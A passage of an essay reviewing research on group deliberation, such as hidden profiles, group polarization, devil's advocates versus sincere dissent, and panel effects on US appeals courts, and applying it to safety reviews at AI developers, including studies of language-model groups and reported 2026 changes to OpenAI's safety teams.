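Seeking out dissent can fail to uncover a hidden profile. If the chair of the invented review asks whether anyone disagrees, all four people can honestly say no. The chair would do better to ask each of them, before anyone states a preference, what they know that the others may not. The experiments also provide little evidence of how often hidden profiles occur outside the laboratory, because the experimenters deliberately made the shared facts favor the wrong choice. In a real review, the shared facts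 will often favor the right one. Nielsen adds that the groups in these studies used fairly unstructured discussion, and thinks that good facilitation or tools could probably avoid many of the failures.

### Like-minded groups

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, a tendency that psychologists call group polarization. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied it with more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service, divided into over 500 mock juries. Each juror first judged a punitive damages case alone, and then the jury discussed it and reached a verdict. When jurors rated how severely to punish the company, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. When they set an amount of money, the jury's award was systematically higher than the amount its median member had first favoured. The researchers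 attributed these higher awards to people finding it easier to argue for a larger award than for a smaller one.

*Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) attributes group polarization to two causes. People adjust their positions to preserve their reputation and self-image, and a group that leans one way hears mostly arguments for that side. Sunstein expects larger shifts in groups with a strong shared identity and in groups that meet regularly without hearing competing views.

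Both conditions could easily apply inside an AI developer. Members of a safety team who joined because they fear advanced AI may become more alarmed through discussion, while members of a product team who joined because they are excited about it may become more confident. Either shift can happen without new evidence. A shift is not necessarily a mistake, since experimenters measure it against the group's starting position and not against the truth. But the review body may receive two firm opinions and wrongly treat the firmness as a sign of how much each team knows.

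Breaking up the safety team would not clearly help. Sunstein notes, citing research on medical teams, that mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members. He adds that these members may need to talk among themselves before others will hear their views. He also notes that the political scientist James Fishkin's groups of citizens did not systematically polarize when they deliberated. Sunstein credits the setting, in which participants received written material with claims on the various sides. A review body could copy this by requiring a single document that argues both for and against release, which both teams would read before meeting.

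### Groups of language models

AI agents now do part of the research at these companies, which might ask several agents to check an evaluation or a safety argument. Researchers have therefore begun running the same experiments on language models.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked a model the same question many times, with and without showing it a made-up consensus, and compared the answers. Asch could not do this, because a student can't answer the same question afresh a hundred times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou confirmed that the most capable models do conform.

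Groups of language models also have trouble with hidden profiles. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks that a single model can solve if it has all the facts. The experimenters divide some of the facts among several models, which must discuss the task before deciding. If the group fails, the fault lies in how the models exchange information, not in their ability to reason. *Consilience* reports that groups of language models reproduce many of the failures seen in human groups, and that existing communication methods solve only part of the problem.

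A language model has no promotion to lose, so the usual account of reputational influence doesn't fit it well. Models may have picked up deference from human writing or from training that rewards agreeable answers, but these experiments don't establish the cause. A developer should not count ten agreeing agents as ten independent checks, especially if they are copies of the same model and could see each other's answers. The remedies are easier to apply to agents than to people. The developer can question each agent before it sees any other answer, or give all the facts to one agent and skip the group discussion.

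### From strangers to colleagues

The students in Asch's experiments would probably never see one another again. Colleagues at an AI developer share projects, managers and friends, so an objection could affect them for years. They also identify with the people they would contradict. Abrams and colleagues (1990), cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), found that public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another group. This suggests that experiments with strangers may understate the pressure to conform in a close team.

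Other differences may make expert reviewers less likely to conform. Unlike the people matching lines, experts can explain their reasons, run the test again, or send a message after the meeting. Engineers and scientists also work in fields where finding a colleague's mistake can earn respect. The experiments don't show how these opposing effects combine, so neither 36.8% nor any other figure from them is a usable estimate of how often reviewers at a developer hide what they think.

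The experimenters also arranged for the majority to be wrong. In a company, the majority is often right, and a person who gives way to it is often correcting her own error. The experiments show that ordinary people will withhold accurate information under mild pressure and will fail to share it even without pressure. How much a particular company loses this way depends on how often its majority is wrong while someone inside knows better, which laboratory experiments cannot measure.

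A developer could test its own reviewers with fairly little effort. It could write a description of an imaginary model, divide the facts among the reviewers as in the table above, let them hold their usual meeting, and count how many of the worrying facts appear in the written recommendation.

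## Experiments on devil's advocates, genuine dissenters and red teams

A developer that ran this test and found most of the worrying facts missing might appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's leaning regardless of their own view. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which created the post in 1587 to gather the case against each candidate for sainthood and abolished it in 1983.

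In *Wiser*, Sunstein and Hastie argue that assigning someone to play devil's advocate should remove both influences that keep people quiet. Nobody can resent the advocate for objecting, since objecting is the job, and someone told to disagree has no reason to defer to the others. Sunstein and Hastie also quote the psychologist Irving Janis on the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy told his brother Robert to play devil's advocate, and Janis thought this had helped to break up a premature consensus.

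But Sunstein and Hastie don't strongly endorse appointing a devil's advocate, because the research gives the idea only mixed support. Group members know that the advocate is acting, so they discount what she says. The advocate also has little reason to push hard, since she has done her job even if the group refutes her. Sunstein and Hastie conclude that groups do much better to encourage genuine dissent, in which the dissenter believes the objection. This is awkward for a company, which can't make an employee believe an objection by assigning her to argue it.

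### The same words from a sincere dissenter

In two experiments, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared assigned and genuine dissent while keeping the arguments identical. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*.

In the first, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each chose an amount of compensation, and all the amounts were below $150,000. They then read scripted messages, supposedly from the rest of their group. Some participants read only messages that agreed with them. Others read one person's case for a much larger award, which she made either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

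Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, and the advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that it was right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if she seemed more sincere. An accomplice typed the same objections about a management problem in every version. In one she was a genuine dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real view, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the genuine dissenter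 led them to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate didn't have this effect even when the group knew that she believed her own argument.

Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently from a genuine dissenter. They can't change the mind of someone playing a part, and they don't see the courage it takes to disagree sincerely.

Neither experiment used a problem with a right answer, so they can't show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. A longer list of solutions may not include a better one. The fixed script also meant that the sincere dissenter could never contribute a fact the devil's advocate lacked. This sensibly isolated the effect of sincerity, but in a safety review the facts probably matter more. If an objector reveals that a test broke down halfway, her colleagues have a reason to check it whether or not she is playing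 a role.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) made a similar comparison in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, but their participants talked to each other and were 201 employees and managers instead of students. In some of the three-person groups, everyone initially favoured the same option, while others were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did, partly by affecting people's confidence.

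### Groups that start out disagreeing

A fairer test of Sunstein's claim would measure whether groups with genuine dissent choose correctly. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports such a test, in which 135 groups of three students each acted as an airline's selection committee and chose a pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided these facts among the members so that each saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. Most people therefore began by preferring a wrong candidate.

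The researchers asked for these preferences in private and used them to form the groups, so the members of a divided group really did disagree and nobody had to play a part.

| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favour the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
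| Everyone has all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is the best experimental support for Sunstein's view that a mistaken dissenter can be useful. Nobody in those groups had favoured the right candidate at first, yet about a quarter of the groups chose her. Disagreement made people talk longer (about 26 minutes on average, against 15) and mention more of what they knew. In one of the groups that began in agreement, the members told each other which candidate they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any facts.

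These results need some discounting. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 7% and 26% about 4% of the time, so the effect of mistaken dissent isn't firmly established. The 62% may also overstate the benefit of having someone who favours the best candidate, because the researchers could not assign people to that view at random. Someone who spots the right answer from misleading facts may be a better judge or debater. In the original hidden-profile experiment of 1985, groups with conflicting information did no better than the rest (12% against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that experiment was a poor test, since at most 15 of 57 groups held the mix of opinions it was designed to create.

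Even on the most favourable reading, three-quarters of the groups whose dissenters were all mistaken still chose badly, while every group with all the facts chose well. If a developer can give every reviewer all the test results, doing so will probably help more than arranging for them to disagree.

### Why other studies favour the devil's advocate

Management researchers have judged the devil's advocate more favourably than Nemeth has. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the existing experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a related technique in which the critic also argues for a rival plan. The experiments favoured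 the devil's advocate, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. Results also varied with whether participants took an active or passive part.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers used different comparisons. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that past studies found both techniques beat "expert-based approaches" without any built-in conflict. That is a weak test, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one.

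The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Compared the devil's advocate with | Measured | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissent did better |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement in the group | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement did better |
| Schwenk's meta-analysis | No devil's advocate | Quality of judgments | The advocate helped |

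This doesn't fully explain why Nemeth found no significant benefit from a devil's advocate on her measures, while Schwenk found a benefit on his. One possible reason is that a formal procedure for criticism also gives the discussion a structure, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, and the structure may be what helps. Nemeth's scripted exchange held that structure constant. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer some support for this explanation. Groups that used either technique made better recommendations than the average of their own members, which suggests that the procedure helped them use abilities they already had.

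A devil's advocate can also help to uncover a hidden profile. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more deeply hidden. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. So assigning the role doesn't reliably prevent the bad feeling that makes people avoid real dissent.

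Genuine dissent and a devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds, to see whether they would keep investing in a losing option. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed beforehand and they also used a devil's advocate. A formal critic might therefore help a developer more when its reviewers already hold different views than when they all agree.

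### Do red teams do better?

Sunstein and Hastie call red teams more effective than a devil's advocate "according to existing research". They argue that several people objecting together provide social proof, so colleagues take the objection more seriously than they would from one person. They say this can work even when the team's members are only playing a role.

*Wiser* offers only thin evidence for this. It notes that the armed forces and many government offices use red teams, that companies pay hackers to attack their software, and that law firms rehearse big cases against lawyers hired to play the other side. These examples show that organisations find red teams worth paying for, but none compares the decisions of groups that had a red team with those of groups that had a lone devil's advocate or nobody. Most also involve a red team that plays the adversary, where failure is easy to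 see, while a red team that reviews a decision gets no such clear result.

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, noticed the same gap. In his review *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser* (2018), he wrote that red teams might occasionally be useful, as in mock trials, but that he couldn't tell where Sunstein and Hastie's optimism came from. In his notes on *Improving deliberation*, he says there is some evidence from mock trials and war games, but little general evidence that red teams improve group decisions. Nemeth also doubts red teams, because she thinks people who compete in an assigned role still lack sincerity.

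It is plausible that several objectors work better than one, given how much an ally helped the students in Asch's experiments. But Asch measured whether people would say what they saw, not whether a group decided well. In the pilot-selection experiment, groups in which all three members disagreed chose the best candidate 43% of the time, compared with 44% for groups with a single dissenter. Those dissenters weren't working as a team, so this rough comparison doesn't refute Sunstein and Hastie's claim about red teams, but it doesn't support it either. The claim is best treated as an untested guess.

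Procedures that ask people for what they already think or know have somewhat better support. Collins cites a 1995 experiment in which groups brought up more of the facts that only one member had when they were told each member's area of expertise. He also favours the Delphi method, in which people give their opinions and reasons anonymously, read one another's, and revise their own over several rounds. In a review he cites, Delphi groups beat a simple pooling of separate opinions in 12 of 14 studies. But the gains can be small. When students forecast a campus shop's sales, Delphi cut the error by 2.3% relative to the average of their separate forecasts, and ordinary discussion cut it by 0.8%.

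### Language models as objectors

A language model doesn't get tired and has no career to protect, so it can object in every meeting. It might also take some pressure off human dissenters, who would no longer be the only ones to disagree. Researchers have recently tested both ideas.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile about hiring an academic. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings. The share of groups that chose the right candidate was 56.5% with GPT-5 and 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

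It isn't clear how much of this large improvement came from the devil's advocate, because the groups got all three kinds of help. The researchers also counted a group as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to end up unanimous, so the model may have helped some of them partly by getting them to agree. The experimenters had also given each member facts that favoured a different candidate. The members therefore had reasons to disagree, much like those in the groups where Greitemeyer and colleagues found a benefit.

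Even so, groups left most of the private facts unmentioned. The three members of each group together held six such facts about the best candidate. On average, they mentioned 1.7 of these without the model and 2.3 when it addressed the whole group.

Those strangers had no power over one another. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups with a hierarchy more like an office's. They put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option from the seniors, and told everyone that the seniors would decide on the junior's bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI. In a second discussion, half the groups had a model that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could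 also send the model private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own, so that the seniors could not tell that a person in the group disagreed.

The simple objector helped the juniors a little. They felt less marginalised and more satisfied with the discussion, and one said that the model's objections made them feel less alone in standing out. But they felt no safer about disagreeing. Their average score for psychological safety was 4.25 without AI and 4.08 with it on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

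When the AI passed on the juniors' objections, their safety score fell to 3.17 and they felt more marginalised than they had without any AI. The seniors had an excuse to dismiss the objections because they came from an AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. The junior then watched the group dismiss her opinion and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. Across all conditions, the group went with the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

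Only 12 juniors tried each version, and everyone ended up with the same small bonus. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can show how the juniors felt but not whether the groups chose well. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), also reports more satisfaction and no significant change in psychological safety. But the average and spread of the juniors' psychological safety scores with the AI are identical in both papers, so the papers probably share data and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

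A safety team that wants to protect a nervous engineer should probably not have a chatbot raise her objection for her. A human go-between could create the same problem if the listeners can discount the messenger and the engineer can't reply to them.

### What a standing critic can do for an AI developer

Appointing a permanent critic can, at most, make it easier for people at a developer to object. The critic can question a launch without seeming disloyal, and if she speaks early, a colleague who was waiting for someone else to object first may join in. It is uncertain whether people see an assigned critic as a fellow dissenter, because the juniors felt less isolated beside an artificial objector but no safer.

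Permission doesn't give the critic any facts. In the invented review from the previous section, four people each held one worrying fact and had a 30% chance of mentioning it. Suppose the company makes the policy analyst its devil's advocate, and she now mentions hers without fail. The chance that all four facts come out rises from 0.8% to

0.3³ ≈ 2.7%

because the other three people are as likely as before to leave theirs out. If the chair instead asks each person directly for facts that the others may lack, and this raises everyone's chance to 90%, all four facts come out 66% of the time. The 90% is a guess, but the critic would need to get similar answers from her colleagues to be of much use, so she needs time to question them before the meeting.

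Sincere dissent is harder to arrange. A company may do better to put its most worried researcher on the review body as an ordinary member with a known opinion than to appoint her devil's advocate. She would believe what she argued in either role, but Nemeth's second experiment suggests that the appointment could backfire, because the label alone was enough to cancel the effect of a sincere objection.

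Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend choosing group members who already disagree. A developer could do this by privately asking possible reviewers for their verdicts before choosing among them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues admit that this suits a committee formed for one decision better than a standing body with fixed membership. It also does nothing if the dissenters keep quiet, so they advise leaders to invite contributions and make criticism a normal part of discussion. Real disagreement also has drawbacks, including longer meetings and more friction among people who must keep working together.

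An official critic can even do harm if reviewers become more confident in a conclusion without having examined it any better, as participants in Nemeth's first experiment seem to have done. A record that the team answered all nine of a critic's objections should count for little if the critic had read only the same report as everyone else, even though it will look reassuring to an executive.

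## Evidence from courts and committees, and how AI developers differ

Most people in the experiments on dissent had little at stake and would not meet again. Judges on the US federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, decide real cases, usually in panels of three, and sit with the same colleagues for years. These courts, called circuits, assign judges to panels at random, so if judges vote differently depending on who sits with them, their colleagues are probably the cause. The pilot-selection experiment lacked this advantage because its researchers could not randomly assign who held the right view.

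### How colleagues change a judge's vote

In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) studied environmental cases in the Washington court that has done most to shape environmental law. He found that the politics of a judge's colleagues predicted her vote better than her own politics did.

Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, looked for the same pattern in 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 votes, on subjects from abortion to campaign finance. They used the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough measure of her politics, and classed each vote as liberal or conservative. On the subjects where the two parties' appointees differed, the shares of liberal votes were:

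| Judge appointed by | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican president | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| A Democratic president | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees votes much like a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees. Across the whole sample, a judge's own party shifted the share of liberal votes by 13 percentage points, and her colleagues' party shifted it by 14. A *panel effect* is a change in a judge's vote associated with who else sits on the panel.

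A lone judge who goes along with two colleagues is conforming. Sunstein's remedy also requires that she change how they vote, and there is some evidence that this happens. When companies challenged environmental regulations, panels of three Republican appointees ruled against them 27% of the time, while panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee did so 55% of the time. Part of the rise is arithmetic, since the Democratic appointee needs only one other vote to win. But if every judge had voted at her party's average rate regardless of her colleagues, the figures would have been 44% and 53%. The rest of the rise suggests that Republican appointees voted differently when a Democratic appointee was on the panel, although the sample included only 142 environmental cases.

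Sunstein and his co-authors also think that like-minded judges push one another to extremes. To test this, they calculated how often panels would reach a liberal decision if judges ignored their colleagues. The middle column below shows the result of applying their method to each kind of panel, on subjects where the panel's make-up mattered.

| Panel | Liberal decisions if judges ignored colleagues | Actual liberal decisions |
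|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 50% | 64% |

The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels was 35 points, compared with a predicted 23. But almost all of the excess came from panels with a Democratic majority, and all-Republican panels were slightly more liberal than predicted. Sunstein and colleagues call this pattern tentative because judges never vote alone, so nobody knows how they would. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a later book by Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, reports no group polarization in the appeals courts. The evidence that colleagues affect votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that like-minded judges become more extreme.

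Judges' colleagues had no clear effect on their votes in abortion and death penalty cases, perhaps because their convictions on those subjects are too strong. Republican and Democratic appointees hardly differed in criminal appeals, or in cases about government taking private property or Congress's power over commerce, so there was nothing to gain from mixing them. A developer that puts one member of its safety team on every review body could get any of these results. The mix matters only if the safety team judges the question differently from the other members, and if at least some members are open to changing their minds.

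Later work found similar patterns. In *Studying Judges with Numbers*, the first chapter of a book that extended the sample to 6,408 decisions, Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006) again found that the appointing president's party mattered, but also that the law constrained judges even in hard cases. In *Depoliticizing Administrative Law*, Miles and Sunstein (2009) found that one-party panels voted in the most politicised way in cases about federal agencies. Under President George W. Bush, panels of three Democratic appointees were especially likely to strike down the administration's conservative decisions.

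### Are mixed panels right more often?

These figures don't measure whether mixed panels decide better, because a liberal vote isn't necessarily correct and disputed affirmative action cases have no agreed right answer to check votes against. In the pilot-selection experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew which candidate was best.

We also can't tell from the figures why a judge's vote changed. Sunstein and his co-authors list several possibilities. Her colleagues may have persuaded her. She may have kept her doubts to herself because a dissent is extra work and wouldn't change the result. Or she may have traded her vote for a more moderate opinion. Her vote would be the same whether the panel persuaded her by sharing its reasoning, as it should, or she hid her doubts, which is what Sunstein warns against.

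The legal scholars Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller offered a partial answer in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), which measured whether panels followed a legal rule instead of which outcomes they reached. The *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. When the doctrine went against the majority's political preference, mixed panels followed it nearly twice as often as one-party panels did. Cross and Tiller concluded that a lone judge from the other party acts as a whistleblower, because she can threaten to write a dissent showing that the majority ignored the law, and the majority would rather follow the law than be exposed.

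This is better evidence than a count of liberal votes, but it doesn't prove that the lone judge's presence made the panel more faithful to the law for its own sake. When the doctrine went against the majority's politics, it usually favoured hers. A majority that gave way to her because she cared more about the case would therefore vote the same way as one that feared exposure. Following a doctrine is also only one part of deciding a case well.

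Even if Cross and Tiller are right, their whistleblower relies on three things that a company may not have: a rule that existed before the case, a dissent that anyone can read, and a higher court that might act on it. A safety reviewer who says "this feels too risky" has none of these. If the company wrote down beforehand what test result would stop a release, she can at least point out that the result crossed the line. But her objection still has to reach someone the executives have some reason to worry about.

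### Judges who disagree and say nothing

Federal judges have about as much protection as anyone could give a dissenter. They serve for life, nobody can cut their pay, and the law has a long and respectable tradition of dissent. But Epstein, Landes and Posner argue in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) that judges often vote with a majority they disagree with, which they call *dissent aversion*. Posner was an appeals judge at the time.

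They explain this by saying that a dissent burdens its author and rarely achieves much. The dissenting judge has to write it on top of her assigned opinions. It also makes work for the majority, who have to answer it and may be less willing to join her opinions later. In a sample of 1,025 published decisions from around 1990, a dissent added about 1,400 words to the majority's opinion, which averaged about 3,500. Judges in the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in the sample. A dissent's main benefit was to raise the chance that the Supreme Court would take the case, but only from 1.7% to 9%.

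Epstein and his co-authors use an invented court to show how much disagreement a low dissent rate can hide. Five of its judges are Republican appointees and seven are Democratic ones. A Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees in 38% of her cases, disagrees with them in 40% of those, and dissents in a quarter of the disagreements. Her dissent rate is therefore

0.38 × 0.40 × 0.25 ≈ 3.8%

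Counting every judge, about 8% of the invented court's decisions would include a dissent, close to the real figure for published decisions, even though its lone judges keep quiet about three out of four disagreements. An AI developer therefore can't take a shortage of recorded objections as a sign that its reviewers agree. The match doesn't show that real judges suppress as many disagreements, because the researchers chose the inputs.

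Dissent rates differ among real courts in ways that fit the theory. Between 1990 and 2006, a circuit with 10% more judges had a dissent rate about 6.5% higher, probably because any two of its judges sat together less often and had less reason to keep each other happy. A circuit with 10% more cases per judge had a dissent rate about 7% lower. Circuits whose judges were further apart politically also had more dissents, though their judges may only have disagreed more often, rather than being more willing to say so.

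The finding about court size is less secure than the one about workload. When the Fifth Circuit, which had 25 judges, split in two in the early 1980s, its dissent rate fell from an average of 3.6% to 1.7%. That would fit the idea that judges in smaller courts avoid upsetting each other. But the court had grown to 25 judges only shortly before the split, and for most of the earlier period it had about 15, hardly more than the 13 it had afterwards. When Epstein and colleagues separated the effects of size and workload, the rise in cases per judge explained the fall, and the number of judges had no significant effect.

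The Supreme Court fits this too. Its justices sit together in every case, which should make dissent more awkward, yet 62% of its decisions include one. Each justice writes only 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge. The Court's dissent rate is at least seven times that of the appeals courts, and Epstein and co-authors calculate that having nine judges rather than three would only about double the rate. Some justices still switch to the majority. Justice Byron White did so in 22.5% of the cases where he first voted with the minority, but moved the other way in only 3.3% of the cases where he began in the majority.

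Dissent aversion also offers a different explanation of panel effects. Suppose one judge cares a great deal about a case and her two colleagues lean mildly the other way. Her threat to dissent is believable because she would find the effort worthwhile, so one colleague may give way to avoid the trouble and the other may follow. She would then have changed the decision without giving them any new information. Epstein and co-authors doubt that liberal and conservative judges often persuade each other about ideology, because they rarely start from the same premises.

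That is a problem for Sunstein's use of the courts, because his argument is about information that a group fails to get, and a good part of the panel effect may have nothing to do with information. A safety review is no better if a loud objector wins because everyone else is tired. But dissent aversion gives more support than he needs to his second step, that people hold back what they think. If judges with jobs for life hold back to avoid extra work and a colleague's irritation, a promise not to punish objectors won't be enough to get a company's employees to speak. The workload finding also suggests that a reviewer who has to assess three models at once and write up any objection in her own time will probably object less than one who has a week set aside for it.

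### Committees whose results are easier to judge

Investment clubs, whose members pool savings and vote on which shares to buy, make decisions that are easier to judge because their returns can be measured. In *Why Societies Need Dissent*, Sunstein cites the sociologist Brooke Harrington's research on American clubs. The clubs with the worst returns were mainly social, and their members usually voted unanimously after little open debate. Members of the best-performing clubs had fewer social ties and disagreed more often.

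This evidence has limits. People chose which club to join, and those who joined to socialize may have cared less about returns from the start. Members may also tolerate arguments more easily when their club is making money. Still, the result is a useful warning for AI developers, whose staff often share friends and housemates.

Research on central banks has tested whether people still dissent when outsiders can read what they said. In 1993, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay of several years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), compared what members said before and after the change. Once members knew that the public would eventually read their words, they became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals, even though nobody could dismiss them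 for disagreeing and the transcripts would appear only after the decision had stopped mattering to markets.

### Judge, committee member and employee

The table compares employees of AI developers with judges and central bankers. Some differences strengthen Sunstein's case by making silence more likely or more harmful at a developer than in a court, while others weaken it by making dissent less useful at a developer. The entries for developers describe a typical company, and arrangements vary.

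| | Appeals judge | Central bank committee member | AI company employee | Effect on Sunstein's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | For life | Fixed term, often long | Employer can usually dismiss her | Strengthens: objecting is riskier |
| Votes | One each | Usually one each | Often advises an executive who decides | Weakens: the executive can ignore her |
| Who supplies the facts | Opposing lawyers, to all judges alike | Mostly staff, to all members alike | She and her colleagues do, each holding different parts | Strengthens: her silence can hide a fact |
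| Published reasons | Yes, including dissents | Usually minutes or votes | The company may publish test results, rarely its disagreements | Strengthens: others copy verdicts without seeing the reasons |
| Appeal | To a higher court | None, but the committee meets again soon | Perhaps to senior management or the board | Strengthens: fewer chances to catch an error |
| Financial stake | Must withdraw from the case | Rules limit investments | Often holds shares | Mostly strengthens: objecting may cost her money |
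| Secrecy | Private discussion, public evidence | Private discussion, mostly public data | Evidence is often secret, even from colleagues | Both: outsiders can't object for her, but colleagues can't easily check her claim |
| Time pressure | Weeks or months per case | Fixed calendar | Launch dates and competitors | Strengthens: people under pressure object less |
| Who bears the harm | The parties, and people in later cases | The whole economy | Users and the public, as well as the company | Weakens: a well-informed company may still accept a risk to others |

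Most rows strengthen his case, but they don't deserve equal weight, and the source of the facts is probably the most important difference. An appeals judge who says nothing withholds an opinion about evidence that her colleagues have also read. The lawyers on each side had reason to bring out whatever the other side left out, so the panel is unlikely to lack a fact because one judge stayed silent. Nobody has that job in an ordinary safety review, so one engineer's silence can keep the reviewers from learning about a failed test. Court evidence is therefore a poor test of the part of Sunstein's argument that matters most to an AI developer, and it may understate the harm that silence does there.

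The difference in voting power matters nearly as much, and it weakens Sunstein's case here. A lone dissenter on a three-judge panel needs to persuade only one colleague to win. An employee who advises a chief executive may persuade every other adviser and still lose, because the executive makes the decision. The influence that Democratic appointees had on environmental cases is therefore weak evidence of what a safety adviser without a vote could achieve. Her influence depends on whether the executive wants to hear her assessment, or has promised someone that a bad test result will stop the launch.

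The row on who bears the harm shows a limit that applies even to a perfect process. Sunstein argues that dissent helps a group decide better, where "better" means by the group's own standards. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients were not part of the group. More dissent inside the company helps them only if the company already cares about their safety or fears being sued.

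The lack of published reasons is easier to fix. In *Precedential Cascades* (1999), the law professor Eric Talley questioned whether courts would often fall into informational cascades. Judges explain their decisions, so a later court can see whether an earlier ruling rests on new reasoning or repeats the one before it. Judges also serve for a long time, so they have repeated chances to revisit a question and correct mistakes. A safety reviewer may see only that three colleagues approved, and those colleagues may have changed jobs before anyone learns whether they were right.

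A developer could borrow the first protection by asking each reviewer for written reasons that the next can read. Written reasons make it harder to copy a verdict blindly, but the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that a verbatim record of who said what may make people more cautious. A sensible compromise might be to keep a full record of the evidence and formal objections but leave the discussion off the record. The protection of long tenure is harder to reproduce in an industry where people change jobs so often.

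### Where OpenAI's safety teams sit

Unlike judges, employees often report to the colleagues they might contradict, so a company's choice of who manages its safety staff affects how freely those staff can speak. According to press reports, OpenAI twice changed who manages its safety staff in the summer of 2026, though the company disputes part of that account.

In July, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese and made her vice president of research and safety, a new title. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, citing Wired, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models and shape decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. Critics replied that a safety team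 inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

The second change concerned Preparedness, the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's denial on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

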